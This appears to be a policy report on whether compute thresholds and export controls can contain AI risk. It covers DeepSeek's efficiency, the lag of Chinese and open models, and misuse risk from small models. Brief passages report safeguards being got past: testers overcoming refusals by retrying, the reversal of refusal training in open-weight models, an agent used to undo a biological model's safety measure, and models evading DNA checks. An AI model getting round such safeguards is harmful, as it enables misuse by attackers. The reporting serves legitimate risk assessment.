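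Only the mixture-of-experts design greatly reduces the number of operations. By the usual formula, V3's pre-training took 3.3 × 10^24 operations in 2.66 million chip-hours, and Llama 3.1 405B's took 3.8 × 10^25 in 30.8 million. Both come to about 340 trillion operations per second per chip. DeepSeek's engineering got as much computation out of each H800 as Meta got out of each H100, and V3 was cheaper because it needed less than a tenth as many operations.

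The distinction matters when using DeepSeek as evidence about thresholds. DeepSeek's work on slow connections between chips responded most directly to the export rules, but it would not help a company stay under a legal compute threshold. The mixture-of-experts design would help, but companies that were not short of chips used it too. The French company Mistral, which the controls did not affect, had released a mixture-of-experts model a year before DeepSeek's V3.

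### Whether scarcity or the existing trend explains DeepSeek-V3

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls may be speeding up China's progress, because engineers there are finding ways to do more with limited computing. DeepSeek's chief executive gave this view some support when he said, as Sanderson and colleagues report, that bans on advanced chips, not money, had always been the company's problem.

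Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disagreed, arguing in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that V3 cost about what the existing trend would predict. He guessed that the cost of a given level of ability was falling fourfold a year. The leading American models were about a year older than V3, so an equally good model should have cost about a quarter as much. V3 was also weaker than those models, by a factor of two in compute on an estimate he considered generous to V3, so a cost eight times lower would have been normal.

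Amodei did not publish exact costs, but he said Anthropic spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Eight times V3's reported cost is $45 million. By Amodei's reckoning, V3 was slightly behind the trend if Sonnet cost less than that, and ahead of it if Sonnet cost more. He concluded that V3 was on trend at best.

That conclusion depends heavily on the assumed trend, and estimates of the yearly gain in training efficiency range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold. V3 would look exceptional if the gain were 1.6-fold, since the normal saving would have been only about threefold, but slow if the gain were tenfold, since the normal saving would have been twentyfold. Amodei also had an interest in the answer, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he was arguing for stricter controls. But Brookings' side has the harder case to make, because it would need to show that DeepSeek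 improved faster than it would have with more chips, and one efficient model cannot establish that.

DeepSeek may not have been very short of chips. Amodei cited reports that it had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, which he said was within a factor of two or three of what the largest American companies had. If DeepSeek could have used all of them at once, it could have trained V3 in under three days. A small final run is therefore weak evidence of a shortage. Companies also need chips for experiments and for serving customers.

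Amodei's account of why companies look for efficiency also weakens the argument that scarcity speeds up efficiency research. He says leading developers regularly find improvements that stretch compute by a factor of 1.2, sometimes 2, and very occasionally 10. They use the savings to train better models, because more capable models are worth so much. On this view, a company with plenty of chips already has a strong reason to do efficiency research. It can also adopt whatever a company with fewer chips publishes, as he expected American developers to do with DeepSeek's methods.

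V3 does show that efficiency can replace a lot of compute if a developer accepts being somewhat behind. Amodei estimates that it came close to American models seven to ten months older, for much less money.

### How far behind Chinese models are in 2026

Chinese models have trailed the best American ones, which suggests that scarcity has not sped up efficiency research enough to make up for the lost compute. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, gives models from both countries the same tests and uses the answers to estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty. CAISI (2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller gap for a model released in June by Z.ai, another Chinese company.

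| Chinese model | Tests | Comparable American model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | All subjects | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | All subjects | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |

The measured gap between V4 and American models depends on the choice of tests. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 looked about as good as American models only two months old. CAISI used some tests that developers could not have prepared for. On one of these, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a public test of graduate-level science, V4 scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%.

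The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a similar gap between open and closed models in cybersecurity, and evidence that it was closing. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

If leading developers increase their training compute 4.1-fold and algorithmic efficiency triples each year, their effective compute grows about twelvefold a year. An eight-month lag behind them then corresponds to a fivefold difference in effective compute, and a six-month lag to a difference of about 3.5 times. Assuming an eight-month lag, DeepSeek's methods would have been about twice as efficient as the leaders' if it had trained V4 with a tenth of their compute, and no more efficient if it had used a fifth. The companies have not published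 the figures needed to tell which is closer to the truth.

CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 cost less to use than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven tests, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. But these costs depend on the prices companies charge and the computation each answer takes, so they don't measure how efficiently DeepSeek trained the model.

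The gaps also reflect other ways that Chinese companies got around the shortage. Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* cites estimates from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that chips rented abroad supplied nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips a further fifth. Chinese developers also learned from American models. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. A small gap could therefore reflect fast efficiency research, but it could also reflect a limit that many companies could partly avoid.

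### What happens when the overseas chips go

In November 2026 the United States closed much of the overseas route by requiring data centres abroad to get a licence before supplying Chinese companies with more computing power than roughly 750 H100s provide. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some operators already providing such services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. The rule comes closer to a binding limit than the earlier ones, but its effects have barely begun.

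Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, is especially exposed to losing overseas computing because it rents the chips it trains on and prefers foreign providers. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story, cites a person with knowledge of the company who said Moonshot expects the gap between major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The same person thought Kimi K4 could slip to the middle of 2027, and said that Chinese data centres could not make up the shortfall.

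This forecast is evidence that efficiency gains cannot easily replace lost compute. If Moonshot lost half its compute and found no new methods, a six-month training programme would take a year. The company may expect to lose more than half, in which case a doubled interval would allow for some efficiency gains. But it evidently does not expect new methods to restore its old schedule. The forecast is untested and comes from one anonymous source.

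Moonshot's first response has been to look for other compute. It has tried to rent chips in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, according to The Business Times. Moonshot already faced a tight supply while developing K3, when it reportedly pieced together capacity from several cloud companies, as Semafor's *Chinese tech grapples with compute shortage* describes. Energy users similarly saved more by switching inputs than by inventing.

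Z.ai's GLM-5.4 is some evidence on the other side. Z.ai released it in late November, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let the model match others with two to three trillion. If so, better methods made up for smaller size, though not necessarily for less training compute. The release came four days after the new rule took effect, so the rule cannot have prompted the design, though earlier shortages might have.

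Chips are only part of the reason Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, is late. American developers have also become better at blocking distillation. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told VOA that blocking distillation mainly affects later training and the smaller releases between flagships, while limits on remote computing affect the large pre-training runs. If Chinese progress slows in 2027, researchers will have to separate these two effects to judge how well efficiency replaced compute.

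### How much compute an invention takes

Export controls limit the compute companies can use for experiments as well as for finished models. Whether that slows efficiency research depends on how much compute the experiments need. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates this for 36 pre-training improvements that developers used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the models those two built on.

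For each improvement, Barnett calculated the total compute used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, including test versions with parts removed. He also estimated the speed of the hardware, because some ideas need many chips at once but little total computation.

| Improvement | Total operations | Hardware speed, in trillion operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (splits text into tokens) | 9 × 10^18 | 23 |
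| Transformer | 4 × 10^19 | 85 |
| FlashAttention | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
| ZeRO (saves memory by splitting a model's parameters, and the values used to update them, across chips) | Negligible | 50,000 |

Nine of the 36 items on the list needed negligible computation, in several cases because they did the same mathematics faster and researchers could check them without training whole models. The transformer, probably the most important item, took eight chips that are now very old. A developer could repeat all its published experiments 250,000 times within the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations.

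Barnett also found that about half of the improvements could have been developed under a strict cap on total operations, equal to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019 (on the order of 10^21). About half could also have been developed under a hardware cap equal to eight H100s, which cost about $126,000 a year to rent at the hourly rate of $1.80 each that Heim and Koessler assumed. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries.

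The estimates leave out failed experiments, which may have used far more compute than the successful ones. They also leave out most of the later work of showing that an idea still helps in a large model. The second omission matters a great deal if the most valuable methods help only at scale, because a researcher limited to eight chips might invent such a method and discard it. The study also counts improvements without weighing how much compute each one saves, so half of the improvements may provide more or less than half of the gain.

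New improvements are also taking more computation to develop. Among those that needed more than a negligible amount, the total computation used to develop each one grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, the typical one in 2028 will take 10^24 operations and about 1,000 H100s. A cap that would have allowed half of the past improvements could therefore block most future ones, unless researchers adapted.

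Barnett thinks developers might well adapt to a cap. His sample comes from a time when leading developers had plenty of compute and little reason to save it in experiments. Under a strict cap, they could run smaller tests and stop unpromising ones earlier. He also finds it plausible that they would turn to ideas that take less compute to develop and are most useful in models trained with little compute. This would be the clearest case of the mechanism critics describe, but Barnett offers it only as a possibility and has no data on it.

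### Ceilings that fall and limits on research

Some people who want to stop or slow AI have proposed real caps on compute, and they have generally expected more efficient training to make them less effective. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down* (2023), an essay in *Time*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a worldwide ceiling on training compute that governments would lower over the years to make up for better training algorithms.

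The ceiling would have to fall quickly to keep the same abilities out of reach. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a ceiling that starts at 10^25 operations has to drop to about 4 × 10^22 after five years. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, it has to drop to 10^20. Eventually the ceiling would reach the amounts that researchers use to develop new methods. It would get to 10^21, roughly GPT-2's level, in a little over eight years at a threefold yearly gain and in four years at a tenfold gain. It would then restrict efficiency research directly, as well as the training of finished models. But it would also restrict many ordinary users of AI chips, and inspectors would have to monitor much smaller computers.

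MIRI's 2025 draft of an international agreement would prohibit training above 10^24 operations and restrict research into more efficient algorithms. Barnett's results show why someone who wants a lasting cap would also restrict research. If a team with eight H100s can find many of the important methods, a limit on large training runs leaves most efficiency research unaffected. But a research ban is much harder to enforce than a training cap, because some of the research needs only a few people and a small cluster.

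Proposals from late 2026 would instead limit the compute that companies devote to research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which a company cuts the share of its compute used to improve AI capabilities from 66% to 20% and uses much of the rest to serve customers. The limit would cover experiments on algorithms and data as well as training more capable models. A company would log every job on its chips and label each one as capabilities work or other work. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and let an outside auditor check them.

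Unlike a threshold on finished models, such a limit applies to the experiments that produce efficiency gains. Separating safety research from capabilities research is difficult, because safety research can also make models more capable and a company would benefit from labelling capabilities work as safety work. Dean and Larsen accept that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but think additional measures could keep the error to about 6%. A limit set as a share of a company's compute also allows more research as the company buys more chips. If its compute grows to 3.3 times the original amount, 20% of the new total equals 66% of the old one.

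California is considering a narrower version. According to Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and supports the idea, a plan from the state's Government Operations Agency would make companies report every quarter how they divide their compute, including how much goes to AI systems that do AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. The plan is a recommendation to the legislature. Xavier Becerra, the incoming governor, has praised several other parts of the plan but did not mention the cap when he welcomed it.

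The Californian cap would let human researchers keep running their own experiments. It could still greatly affect efficiency if automated research becomes the main source of new methods. A company might respond by giving more chips to its human researchers or by relabeling automated work. Wiblin notes that the law would need a definition of AI research that companies cannot evade this way.

### The objection that a cap stores up a sudden jump

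*AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), by the AI researcher Nora Belrose, argues that if governments forbid larger training runs, talented researchers will work on algorithms instead. Meanwhile, chips will keep getting better and more plentiful. When the cap ends, developers can combine the new algorithms with the unused computing power, and capabilities will rise as much in months as they otherwise would have in years, leaving society less time to notice problems and adapt.

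Suppose a cap holds training runs at 10^26 operations for three years, while the compute that developers could have used grows by a factor of 4.1 each year. When the cap ends, they can train with 69 times as much compute as it allowed. That jump happens whether or not anyone has worked harder on algorithms. How they then compare with developers in a world that never had a cap depends on how much efficiency improved during those three years.

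| Yearly efficiency gain during the cap | Total gain over three years | Effective compute afterwards, compared with no cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times (research slows) | 8 | 0.3 |
| 3 times (no change) | 27 | 1 |
| 4 times (research speeds up) | 64 | 2.4 |

If the cap has no effect on research, developers end up where they would have been anyway, after three years of slower progress and then a sudden rise. They end up further ahead only if the cap speeds up research. Evidence from energy suggests that a cap could speed up research somewhat, but the shortage of compute for experiments works against this. The Chinese record shows no acceleration large enough to settle which effect is stronger.

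The jump could also be smaller than in the example. Companies buy most of their chips because they expect to make money from larger models, so a cap that looked permanent would probably reduce those purchases. If available compute only doubled each year, the jump would be eightfold instead of 69-fold. Customer demand would still sustain some of the growth, since chips bought to run models can often train them too. Even with enough chips, developers would need time to learn to manage training runs much larger than any they had attempted.

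Supporters of caps have some control over how the caps end. A government could raise the limit in steps and test the models at each one. Yudkowsky's ceiling only moves down, so the jump in capability that builds up under it would happen only if the agreement collapsed or somebody cheated. That risk is serious because each year of better algorithms would make cheating easier and more rewarding. The MIRI draft is also meant to slow algorithmic progress in order to reduce this risk.

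Lifting a limit on the share of compute used for research could cause a different kind of jump. The company in Dean and Larsen's example keeps all its chips and uses more of them for customers. If the limit ended, it could move them back almost at once and more than triple its research computing, but it would start from algorithms that had improved more slowly under the limit. An ordinary legal threshold doesn't require anyone to leave computing power unused, so lifting it wouldn't free up computing power in this way.

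## Whether a smaller model with the same abilities poses the same risk

Efficiency research is a problem for safety if it produces small models that can do about as much harm as large ones. The harm a model adds depends partly on its abilities, but also on who can obtain and run it, what safeguards it has, and how well society has prepared by the time it arrives.

For deliberate misuse, a rough formula combines these parts:

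added harm = M × a × u × H

M is the number of people who would try to misuse the model, and a is the share of them who can get its full help despite any safeguards. That help raises each person's chance of success by u, and H is the harm one success causes. A more capable model increases u, while better defences reduce u and H.

Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a model if they could. A company that runs the model on its own servers, with good safeguards, might fail to stop 2% of them. If another developer trains a smaller model with the same abilities and publishes it, perhaps half of the 1,000 could misuse it. With these invented percentages, 25 times as many people get help from the smaller model, so it adds more harm than the larger one unless defenders have cut u × H by a factor of more than 25 in the meantime.

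Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Some have over a trillion parameters, so they are not small by that measure. But several of the best took less than 10^25 operations to train, which puts them below even the EU's threshold.

### Why new dangers tend to appear first in the largest training runs

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, modelled what happens as training gets cheaper. They write a model's performance as

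p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money spent on training compute, f_h converts money into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. Together they can cut costs very quickly. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

The improvement lets more developers afford any given level of performance, which Pilz and his co-authors call the access effect. It also gives every developer more performance for the same money, which they call the performance effect.

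They illustrate this with a large company, a mid-sized one and an individual, each spending a fixed amount. Suppose a dangerous ability appears at a certain level of performance. The large company reaches that level first, then the mid-sized one, and eventually the individual. By then the large company is well past it and may have reached another dangerous ability. Overseeing the largest developers therefore addresses the most severe risks, at least for a time, and the delay before smaller developers catch up gives everyone else a chance to prepare.

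The simple version assumes that all developers benefit equally from new methods and use only models they trained themselves. In practice, the largest companies keep some methods secret and increase their spending faster than others, which lengthens their lead. But if a company publishes a model's parameters, or somebody steals them, the delay disappears because others can use the model without training their own.

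Events in cybersecurity in 2026 fit the prediction. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023. It saw some of the largest jumps in April 2026, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both closed models from leading companies. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of a software flaw. These results don't prove that compute was the reason, since leading companies also have more staff and better data.

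The prediction is weaker where performance has an upper limit. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes earlier work by the same researchers, who compared leading developers with "meek" ones that never increase their spending on compute. The two groups eventually converge on any measure with a fixed limit, such as a test score that cannot exceed 100%. Some dangers may have such a limit. Once a model gives a novice all the help that person can use for a particular attack, a better model adds little, and smaller models can catch up completely.

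### How long smaller models take to catch up

Epoch AI combines many test scores into one capability index and lists the training compute of some models. The table shows a few of these models, with the uncertainty range for each score. The compute estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative.

| Model | Released | Training compute, in FLOP | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 (122–134) |
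| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 (144–154) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 (146–158) |
| gpt-oss-120b (open) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 141 (135–148) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 (143–152) |
| Kimi K2.5 (open) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 (145–155) |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | No estimate | 158 (155–166) |

Less than six months after GPT-5's release, Kimi K2.5 came within two points of its score with about an eleventh of the compute. It also matched Grok 4, which is well above the American threshold, with roughly 1/86 of the compute. If more efficient training alone explained the result against GPT-5, efficiency would be improving more than a hundredfold a year, faster than nearly all estimates. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, may also have trained it on larger models' outputs, and the estimate of GPT-5's compute may be too high.

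Models below the threshold now match, within months, abilities that first appeared in models above it. The leading models have also improved, as Pilz and his co-authors would expect. GPT-5.5, released three months after Kimi K2.5, scored ten points higher.

Other measurements of the delay compare open models with closed ones, regardless of training compute. Lyptus Research tested offensive hacking on 291 tasks and found that open models were about 5.7 months behind, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found in October 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 led the open models in cybersecurity and was six to seven months behind the best closed models.

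Epoch AI looked at models small enough to run on a single gaming chip that costs under $2,500. In August 2025, the best of these matched the best models of any size from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models than large ones for particular tests, so the lag in practical use may be somewhat longer.

### When equal scores overstate a model's ability

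That warning applies to larger open models too. *How far behind are open models* used about 110 comparisons from 17 benchmarks to measure how long open models took to match closed ones. For each benchmark, the researchers set a series of scores, usually 5 percentage points apart, and counted the time from when the first closed model reached each score to when the first open model did.

Open models were 4 to 6 months behind closed models on nine benchmarks with public questions, and 8 to 10 months behind on eight with private questions. Developers of open models may have left some public questions in their training data, or adjusted their models until they scored well on the public tests. The researchers suspect that open models are even further behind on real work, because the large companies that make closed models get more feedback from business customers and care less about test scores.

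The private tests could also exaggerate the difference. To protect the questions, testers often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, where faults can make a model perform slightly worse. Some closed developers have also had access to supposedly private questions. Even so, in both the public and private results, the delay was shortest when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. But AISI found that the delay in cybersecurity had shrunk, so a general average is a poor guide to any one danger.

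Two models can also score equally on short tasks but differ on long ones. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's short hacking tasks, but did only as well as the older Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks. An attacker who needs a model to work alone through dozens of steps would get less help from GLM-5.2 than its short-task scores suggest.

### What a small model can remember

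A model with few parameters can become very good at reasoning, but it cannot store as many facts as a large one. Li (2026) explains why in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. A skill such as arithmetic follows rules, so a better training method can fit it into fewer parameters. But nobody can work out from other facts what year a particular museum opened, so a model has to store the year. If it could be any of about 500 years, storing it takes about 9 bits, because 2^9 is 512.

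Experiments have found that language models store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At 2 bits, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold at most 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes. One with a trillion parameters can hold 250 gigabytes.

Li wrote 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity and tested models of known size on them. Scores rose by about 15 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. He then used 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 to check whether newer models knew more than older ones of the same size. At a given size, scores rose by 0.13 points a month, statistically indistinguishable from no change. On GPQA Diamond, which tests reasoning, they rose by about 2 points a month.

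A small model that matches a large one on a reasoning test probably knows much less. It might be as good as the large model at finding flaws in software but fail to recall an obscure result from virology.

A compute threshold does not impose this limit on how much a model can memorize, though. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and its training compute depends on that number, but Li found that the total number of parameters better predicts the model's knowledge. DeepSeek-V3, for example, can store facts in all 671 billion of its parameters, although its training compute was well below the EU threshold. A developer who wants a knowledgeable model below the threshold can give it many experts, but the model will be harder to run on cheap hardware because all its parameters have to fit in memory.

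The best closed models still store more knowledge. With time to reason, GPT-5.5 answered 70% of the questions on Li's second most obscure level, and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 46%. A model with web access can look up much of what it hasn't stored. Stored knowledge probably matters most when the user doesn't know what to look up, for example when an experiment fails for a reason that only a specialist would suspect.

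### Cyber-attacks

Hacking depends heavily on reasoning about code, which small models can learn well, and running a program usually shows at once whether an attempt worked. Accordingly, open models are close to frontier models at hacking.

AISI compared the models on 70 of its short tasks, which cover skills such as finding flaws in software and breaking encryption. A technically minded beginner could solve the easiest 18, and the hardest 8 normally need an expert with ten years' experience. Each model got five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty.

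The longer test is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until the 11th step and then stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best model at hacking even when it came out. The simulated networks have no defenders who respond to an intruder, so progress on them overstates how far a model would get against a well-protected company.

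CAISI, the American testing body, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it came out, but judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. These comparisons do not settle the question about compute, because Epoch AI's May 2026 list has no estimate of training compute for GLM-5 or GLM-5.1, the two models before GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 is therefore better evidence about open models than about models below a compute threshold.

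A weaker model can make up part of the difference by working for longer. In the Lyptus study, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks that take a person about 3.1 hours when it had two million tokens, and 10.5 hours when it had ten million. An attacker can afford many more tokens with a cheap model, though GLM-5.2's stall suggests that a larger token budget doesn't overcome every obstacle.

### Biology

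The evidence in biology is thinner and mostly comes from written tests. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025, after tests before release had not ruled out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Open models with similar general scores followed within months, without most of the safeguards. It is less clear whether they offer the same help in biology, because broad knowledge matters more there and test scores are weak evidence about work in a laboratory.

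In one of the most direct tests of a below-threshold model, OpenAI trained a version of its open gpt-oss models to be as capable as possible in biology, as a determined attacker might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that this version did about as well as Kimi K2 on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and slightly better than DeepSeek-R1 on questions about laboratory procedures. On a third test, it was not clearly different from any of the three other open models. OpenAI had not given those models this training, so the comparison understates what those models could do. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss added minimal risk to what open models already posed.

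That conclusion is about the risk a single release adds. If every developer compares its model with the best open model already available, each release can add very little risk while the total keeps rising. The comparison also doesn't show how much risk the earlier open models had added.

A trial with people is more informative than a written test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a trial in which Reflection, Beam's developer, had novices use either Beam or Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, to plan how to reconstruct a virus that could serve as a weapon. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help. But the trial had so few participants that it could easily have missed a real effect, one participant had a very unusual result, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

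Models differ more clearly in their safeguards than in their abilities. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports how often 52 models from ten major developers refused dangerous questions about biology. The rates ranged from under 10% to nearly 100%. Many of the models that seldom refused were older or smaller, and no open model refused as many as half of the questions. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that in a separate evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 was a few months behind leading closed models in cybersecurity and biology and refused none of the tasks.

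Older models lower the average for reasons unrelated to size, so these results do not show that small models are inherently harder to make safe. A company can put the same filters on a small model as on a large one if it runs the model on its own servers. But it may have less reason to if the law doesn't require it to assess the small model's risks.

### Specialised biological models

Pilz and his co-authors note an exception to their rule that new dangers appear in the largest training runs. A model trained only on biological data might help someone design a harmful biological agent, and such models need very little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 operations to train. That is a hundred-thousandth of the EU threshold and a thousandth of the threshold for biological models in President Biden's executive order.

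Many specialised models are also freely available. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) describes an active open-source community that is releasing new tools for predicting and designing proteins. Some companies keep their best tools private, which may prevent some misuse but makes it harder for outsiders to find out what the tools can do.

Until recently, a user needed considerable expertise to run these models, but general AI agents have lowered that requirement. In a small case study in GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, someone without expertise in biology used Anthropic's Claude Code to undo a safety measure in a model trained on genetic data. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that a general agent and a biological tool may together have abilities that testers would miss if they tested each separately.

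A specialised model's danger depends partly on the general model that operates it. While only closed frontier models can operate it well enough, their developers can watch for misuse, and laws with compute thresholds apply to at least some of them. These controls weaken once an open model can do the same job, because both models may then be below the threshold and nobody may be able to monitor their use.

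### Why a cheap, copyable model can be worse

In the formula at the start, making a model smaller mainly raises *a*, the share of would-be attackers who can use it, partly because smaller models cost less to run. *The Price of Progress* estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI found that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less.

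The hardware a model needs also affects its risk. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 15 gigabytes and fits on one gaming graphics card, so someone can run it at home without a server company that could notice what they are doing. A trillion-parameter model takes up about 500 gigabytes, so most people would have to rent a server from such a company.

A company that runs its own model can monitor conversations, ban users, improve its filters and withdraw the model if it proves dangerous. Once it publishes the parameters and people download them, AISI points out, it permanently loses these options. The main remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which a user with the parameters can often easily reverse. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying a few more times.

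These arguments are mainly about publication, and a company can publish a large model or keep a small one private. But a model's size and the risk from publishing it are connected. Far more people can use a published model with few parameters than one that needs a rack of chips, and efficient training gives more companies a capable model to publish. Even if 19 out of 20 companies keep such a model private, one release makes the ability public.

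### What defenders can do with a few months

The opposing argument is that a smaller model rarely brings a new danger. If a large model had the same ability six months earlier, its developer and government testers have had time to learn what it can do, and defenders have had time to use it. In the formula, this lowers u and H for everyone who obtains the smaller model.

The argument works best in cybersecurity, where the leading model can find flaws before attackers with a weaker model do. There are signs that this is happening. Anthropic says Project Glasswing, its effort to find such flaws with AI, has identified over 10,000 severe vulnerabilities. Epoch AI found a spike in published reports of severe flaws in July 2026. The highest monthly count before Mythos Preview was roughly 490. Part of the increase may come from more people looking for flaws, and some of the published flaws may not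 have been repaired.

Fixing a flaw can temporarily help attackers, because software makers sometimes publish the code for a fix before the update reaches users, and the change reveals where the flaw was. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A model can do this without finding a new flaw, as long as it produces the attack before users install the update. A six-month lead in finding flaws is therefore worth less to defenders if users install updates slowly.

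In biology, a few months is probably too short to prepare defences. Pilz and his co-authors suggest controls on laboratory equipment and checks on orders of synthetic DNA, which could stop an attacker who already has the necessary knowledge, but these take time to set up in many countries and companies. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* argues for starting this work before models' biological abilities jump as their hacking abilities did, and warns that frontier models are getting better at evading DNA checks. A more advanced model may not help enough with defence either, since even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker one.

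Defenders also need to know when their time to prepare has started. A law with a compute threshold can help, because the report a developer must file on a large model also gives defenders warning of the smaller models that will follow. If an efficient developer reached a new ability first with a model below the threshold, the law would not require anyone to report it.

The delay before other developers can build a dangerous model helps least when nobody can control that model. Pilz and his co-authors consider a leading developer that recognises this problem in its own model and decides not to use it. Training still gets cheaper every year, so more developers become able to build the same thing, and one of them may be less careful. The delay is useful only if researchers learn to control such models, or governments agree to prevent them, before other developers catch up.

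## Frontier models trained below the line in 2026

A compute threshold gives early warning of new dangers only if they appear first in models above it. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which put them below the American threshold. None of the models below that threshold is a "frontier model" under the three state laws.

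### What Anthropic disclosed

According to the Chinese technology news site IT之家, McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses to train Claude, and that some Claude models took considerably less than 10^26 operations. He said much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms. He thinks progress could speed up as AI systems do more of the algorithmic research, even if training runs hardly grow. AI companies usually keep their compute figures secret from competitors. McCandlish accepted that publishing Anthropic's would hurt the company somewhat, but thought the matter had become too important to keep quiet about.

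He did not name the models, give the training compute for any of them or explain how Anthropic counts it. Anthropic sells models in several sizes, so "most" could mean all the small ones and a few of the larger ones, with the largest above the threshold. Only his remark about frontier-advancing models rules out the possibility that only the cheap, less impressive models are below the threshold.

If a model is near the threshold, a company that counted only pre-training compute could report a total below it even though the legal total, which includes reinforcement learning, is above it. There is no sign that Anthropic left anything out, but nobody outside the company can check.

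McCandlish also expects that the threshold of 10^25 operations, which Anthropic has recommended for large developers since June 2026, might bring more Claude models under the rules. That could happen only if some of them were trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Any such model that Anthropic offers in Europe is already over the EU's threshold, so the gap for these models is in American law.

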